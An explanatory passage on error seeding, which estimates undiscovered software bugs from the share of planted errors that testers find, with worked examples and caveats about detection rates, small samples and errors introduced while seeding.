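Software engineers have long planted errors for another purpose, to estimate how many real ones their testers have missed. They call this error seeding, and usually credit the idea to Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM in the early 1970s. The developer adds a known number of errors to a program, and testers who don't know which errors are planted look for all they can find. The share of planted errors that they find serves as an estimate of the share of real ones:

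estimated unseeded errors = unseeded errors found × seeded errors / seeded errors found

If a developer seeds 20 errors and the testers find 15 of them, they have found 75%. If they also find 6 errors that nobody planted, the estimated total of unseeded errors is 6 × 20 / 15 = 8, which leaves 2 still to be found. To make this estimate, the developer needs to count the unmatched reports that describe real errors.

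The estimate assumes that seeded and unseeded errors are equally easy to find. This is doubtful for critics, because the models that reviewed Mahmud's circuit designs missed real bugs about three times as often as planted ones. If the testers in the example found only 37.5% of the unseeded errors, half the rate for seeded ones, then the 6 they found came from a total of 16. Seeds that are unusually hard to find make the estimate too high instead.

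The sample is also small. Finding 15 of 20 seeded errors is compatible with a true detection rate from about 53% to 89%, which would put the total between 7 and 11 even if the assumption holds. Somebody still has to judge the unmatched reports to keep false ones out of the count.

Collateral errors distort the result, and the formula provides no way to detect this. Suppose the injector accidentally caused 2 of the 6 unseeded errors while planting the seeds. The testers then found only 4 errors that were in the program from the start, so the estimate for those should be about 5.3, and the original figure of 8 is 50% too high.

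If the developer has the original program, they can separate the two groups and use the same method to estimate the number of collateral errors. The testers found 2, which would imply about 2.7 in total if collateral errors are as easy to find as planted ones. This estimate means very little for one program, but over several hundred items it would give the developer a rough idea of how many collateral errors no critic has reported.
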